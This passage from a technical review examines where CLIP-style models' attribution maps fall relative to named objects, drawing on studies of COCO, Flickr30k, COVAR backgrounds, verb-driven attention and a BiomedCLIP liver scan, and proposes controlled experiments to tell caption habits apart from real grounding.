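Moeller and colleagues looked at the regions directly. They collected COCO objects for which less than 20% of the positive attribution fell inside the box, about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models, and sorted them by hand into five types:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as ball courts, bathrooms and offices
- attribution that spills over the edge of the box
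- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- objects that the model mistakes for something else
- difficult or unusual scenes

Scenes with familiar combinations of objects made up about half of the failures in all three models. Moeller and colleagues also often found positive values between a word and the wrong object in places such as tennis courts, kitchens and streets. They suggest that the contrastive loss may not train the model well enough to tell apart objects that usually appear together, and propose adding training examples, possibly artificial ones, that break up the usual combinations.

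This fits the calculation above, but "about half" is hard to interpret without knowing how common these scenes are among the maps that succeed. COCO contains many images of bathrooms and ball games. If half of all the tested objects came from such scenes, the maps would fail there no more often than elsewhere. Box size could also contribute to the failures, because toothbrushes and tennis rackets are small. A stronger test would sort the successful maps in the same way and compare objects with boxes of similar size.

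The category also describes the scene rather than the cause of the error. If a map misses the toothbrush in a bathroom, the error counts as a correlated-scene error whether the model relied on the sink or failed to detect a brush a few pixels wide.

### The same architecture with different training data

If the captions shape the maps, models with the same architecture but different training data should produce different maps. Moeller and colleagues found large differences. The table gives the median energy, the share of positive attribution inside the object's box, for ViT-B/16 models before and after further training on the dataset used for the test:

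| Original training data | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |

The further training (fine-tuning) took five passes through the data with the ordinary contrastive loss. It used no bounding boxes and left the architecture unchanged.

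General accuracy doesn't explain the differences before tuning. The ViT-B/16 trained on the largest DataComp collection has much lower energy in the table than OpenAI's, but Shankar and colleagues list a higher ImageNet accuracy for it, 73.5% compared with 68.6%.

The original captions may be responsible, but the models also differ in their training images, the number of examples they processed and other settings. OpenAI has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can compare its captions with those used for the other models.

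The explanation method could also contribute, because Integrated Jacobians starts from vectors that already mix information from different patches. If one model mixes more than another, its map will be more spread out even if both models recognise the object equally well. Running FIxLIP on the same models would help check this.

### Better grounding or a closer fit to COCO

Fine-tuning on COCO almost doubled the DataComp model's energy. Moeller and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence that fine-tuning improves grounding, and that CLIP needs explicit training on some kinds of object before it can connect their names with the right regions.

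Another possibility is that the model could already recognize the objects and adapted to COCO's captions. Text from the web often names a product or an event, while COCO's captions are sentences that people wrote to describe photographs. After five passes through these captions, the model may respond more precisely to a noun in a COCO caption without improving on other kinds of captions.

For the LAION model, the classes that gained the most were horse, bench, giraffe, airplane and clock. Its huge web training set almost certainly included pictures of horses paired with the word "horse". For these classes, the gains seem at least as likely to come from adaptation to COCO as from filling a gap in what the model had learned.

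The batch size supports the same explanation. Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned with 64 image-caption pairs at a time, so a photograph of a tennis match was rarely compared with many other tennis captions. Training on such small batches does less to teach the model to tell the racket from the court than training on batches of 32,768 would.

Some evidence also suggests that grounding improved after fine-tuning. In images with two objects, the attribution between one object's name and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases before fine-tuning and 70.1% after. The model therefore separated the objects slightly better, though the change is small compared with the rise in energy.

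Testing each tuned model on a dataset it was not tuned on would distinguish the two readings. But in the published table, Moeller and colleagues report results for each tuned model only on the dataset they used to tune it, and they report scores on the template captions only for the untuned models.

Results on Flickr30k suggest that unfamiliar data is only part of the problem. Even after fine-tuning on Flickr30k, the other five models scored below OpenAI's untuned model on it, with a best score of 54.6 against 64.4 for OpenAI's. On COCO, the tuned LAION, DFN and DataComp models roughly matched the untuned OpenAI model. Flickr30k's smaller training set may not have been enough to close the gap.

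The lower scores on template captions are also inconclusive. Median energy fell from 72.3 on COCO to 57.0 for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and from 49.4 to 40.0 for LAION's. A dependence on caption style could explain the drop, since a template such as "subject predicate object" produces sentences unlike most captions, but the images, objects and boxes changed as well. For OpenAI's model, the share of objects with over 80% of the attribution inside the box fell only from 35.7% to 31.7%, so the best maps were almost as common and most of the drop came from the other maps. Smaller or more crowded objects could have that effect without any change in how the model handles sentences.

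### A verb whose map falls on the cake

In their August 2026 gaze study, Shankar and colleagues tested words that, unlike those discussed so far, name none of the objects in the picture. They took 18 scenes from an experiment in which people listened to a sentence while looking at a picture. Each scene shows a person and four objects and is paired with two verbs, the more specific of which suits only one of the objects. When people heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before the speaker named it. After "the boy will move", they looked at various objects that a boy could move.

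CLIP's maps showed a similar pattern. The table shows how much the more specific verb raised the cake's lead in attribution over the other objects, measured at the verb and the following "the", before the noun:

| Model | Negative values set to zero | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.262 | 0.226 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 0.227 | −0.834 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 0.263 | −0.152 |
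| ViT-L/14, DFN | 0.318 | −4.42 |

When negative values were set to zero and the rest rescaled, the effect was statistically significant in every model. It nearly disappeared once the sentence reached "cake", averaging 0.033. Without normalisation, the effect was not significant in any model, and three of the four estimates had the opposite sign. The raw values are on different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared. The finding is therefore about where the positive values fall, and it does not hold for the sum of all values, which Integrated Jacobians divides.

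Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate a learned association between eating and cakes from a prediction based on the whole sentence, because only the verb changes.

A third possibility is that words after the verb can affect its value. Shankar and colleagues encoded the complete sentence once and then added up the columns from the first word to the verb. They justify this by noting that the vector at "eat" cannot draw on "cake", a later word. But the value for "eat" also depends on the final caption embedding, which does include "cake".

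A small model shows how the noun can change the verb's value. Let one number in the caption embedding be the product e · c, where e is 1 for "eat" and 0 for "move", and c is 1 if the caption contains "cake". Both are 0 in the reference. Along the line from the reference to the caption, the two features are αe and αc, so the verb's contribution is

e ∫₀¹ αc dα = ec/2

Suppose that the cake's patches change the matching number in the image embedding by 0.12. The attribution between the verb and the cake is then:

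| Caption | Verb's value on the cake |
|---|---|
| "the boy will eat the cake" | 0.06 |
| "the boy will move the cake" | 0 |
| "the boy will eat" | 0 |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern in the gaze study, although "eat" has no connection with the cake until the caption names the cake. Both full captions end in "cake", which rules out an effect of that word alone but not of its combination with "eat".

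CLIP's text encoder can combine words in this way. In its last layer, the end-of-text token divides a fixed amount of attention among all the words, so strong attention to "cake" leaves less for "eat". Scaling the final vector to length one also makes each word's gradient depend on the other words. How much this contributes to the measured effect is unknown. A direct test would encode "the boy will eat" and "the boy will move" as complete captions and compare their maps.

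One result comes close to that test. Shankar and colleagues used the text encoder alone to compare the sentence up to each point with the names of the four objects. The more specific verb raised the similarity to the right name by only 0.007, which was not significant (p = 0.081). These similarities vary little, so this increase is not comparable with the numbers in the table. Still, without the later noun, the verb's connection with the object was weak. Shankar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weakness, that the effect becomes clear only when the model links the verb to the picture.

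Two of the 18 scenes also show why a missing effect should be interpreted carefully. After "the woman will bathe", the best model did not favour the baby, but people also tend to understand the unfinished sentence as the woman bathing herself. After "the chef will slice", the model did not favour the fish, but it also failed to find the fish when the caption named it.

### Moving objects to new backgrounds

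Agarwal and colleagues changed the scene and kept the object. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), blocks one group of similar patches at a time. Setting the attention to those patches to zero in every layer prevents the class token from collecting their information, which avoids putting grey squares in the image. If sₖ is the CLIP score with group k blocked, the importance of the group is

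wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

An error counts as background-driven if the map for CLIP's wrong answer overlaps more with the background than with the object. If the map overlaps more with the object, GPT-4o judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

Contrary to a common assumption, unusual backgrounds explain few of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimals, a collection that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background accounted for only 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike.

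Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset that controls the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a beach to a living room. This produced 33,000 images. They also made 11 altered versions of each, such as by flipping the image or shrinking the object, for a total of 396,000.

With the new backgrounds, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. In an ordinary photograph, the water around a water ouzel leads CLIP to the right answer, so counting only its errors would underestimate how much it relies on backgrounds. Some of the drop may come from traces of the editing. Placing each object in front of another background of its usual kind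 would measure that part.

CLIP's specific wrong answers are harder to explain as a result of the image editing. When the background was railway tracks, CLIP's most common answers included "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", whatever the object was. A desert led to "Arabian camel" and a swamp to "bullfrog". When the editor shrank an elephant on a railway track, CLIP changed its answer from "African elephant" to "freight car". Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training data in which tracks and trains appear together. That is plausible, though they did not count how often the two appear together in any training set.

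COVAR also allows a check on the large differences between training datasets. These are the results for two ViT-B/16 models:

| Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Errors from background | Accuracy, object shrunk | Errors from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |

Slightly fewer of the DataComp model's errors here came from the background. We would expect more if its low energy on COCO came from matching scenes instead of objects. This is evidence against caption habits as the main reason for its diffuse maps, although the two tests differ in their images, texts and explanation methods.

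Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background's share of the errors in both models. Part of that increase may come from how Agarwal and colleagues classify errors. A smaller object covers fewer patches, so any imprecision in the map moves a larger part of the map onto the background. The two highest background shares among the 18 models, 50.7% and 45.7%, came from models with 32-pixel patches, the largest size tested.

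### "Hepatic" outside the liver

Caption habits may be harder to notice in medicine, because readers need to know the anatomy to see that a map is wrong. Rymarski and colleagues found a possible case when they turned a scan of a liver abscess upside down. BiomedCLIP seemed to match the phrase "multiloculated hepatic abscess" with areas outside the liver. When they explained the caption's word fragments separately, "hepatic" dominated. They suggest that the word appears in the captions of many such scans, so the model may also have linked it with neighbouring organs.

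This is a tentative explanation of a single image. Medical scans have a standard orientation, so the model may instead associate "hepatic" with a certain part of the picture. In another scan, it distinguished the left breast from the right, probably by position, but failed to do so after Rymarski and colleagues transformed the image. If the match with "hepatic" stays in the same part of the frame when the scan is rotated, position is the likely reason, but if it moves with the neighbouring organs, the model more likely associates the word with those organs. Replacing "hepatic" with "renal", which refers to the kidneys, in the captions of upright scans would show whether the match outside the liver depends on the word "hepatic".

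### Tests that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether caption style affects grounding by keeping the images and rewriting the captions. Each COCO photograph would get its original caption, a template caption and one in the style of web text, all naming the same object. The box would stay the same, so any difference in energy could only come from the text. Running this test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the gain on COCO depends on COCO's caption style. If the tuned DataComp model stayed near 72 with all three captions, adaptation to that style would be an unlikely explanation for the gain.

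Testing whether a word matches its object or the usual scene requires changing both. For the caption "a person holding a snowboard", which does not mention snow, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Snowy slope | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Board visible | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Board removed | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Removing the board lowers the score by 0.03 on the slope and 0.07 on the lawn. Someone who tested only the ordinary photograph would conclude that the board hardly matters, because the snow makes up for much of its absence. Changing the slope to a lawn lowers the score by 0.04 with the board and 0.08 without it, so this model uses both the board and the scene. Scoring the same images against the caption "a person holding a suitcase" would show how much of the scene's effect doesn't depend on the word "snowboard". The same editing program should produce all four images,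 including the ordinary one, so that any traces it leaves are similar in each.

The gaze study needs a similar change. Shankar and colleagues propose scenes with two edible objects, one of which people associate more strongly with eating. If "eat" is linked more strongly to that object, the likely reason is an association between the words. They also suggest changing the person while keeping the verb, since a prediction from the whole sentence should depend on who is eating.

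The fine-tuning experiments don't tune a model on one dataset and test it on another. The LAION model's median energy on Flickr30k was 38.2 without tuning and 54.6 after tuning on Flickr30k itself. If tuning on COCO raised the Flickr30k median close to 54.6, the tuning would have improved grounding in a way that carries over to other photographs. If the median stayed near 38.2, the gain on COCO would be mostly adaptation to that dataset. Both datasets pair everyday photographs with descriptions written by people, so the template captions or photographs with web text would be a harder test.

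Fine-tuning could also test the role of the captions directly. One copy of a model would train on COCO's original captions, and another on the same photographs with captions that each name a single object. The second copy's photographs would still show rackets on tennis courts, but no caption would mention both. If its map for "racket" fell on the racket more often than the first copy's did, naming the objects together would be part of the problem. If the two maps were equally diffuse, the more likely cause would be that the objects appear together in the photographs.
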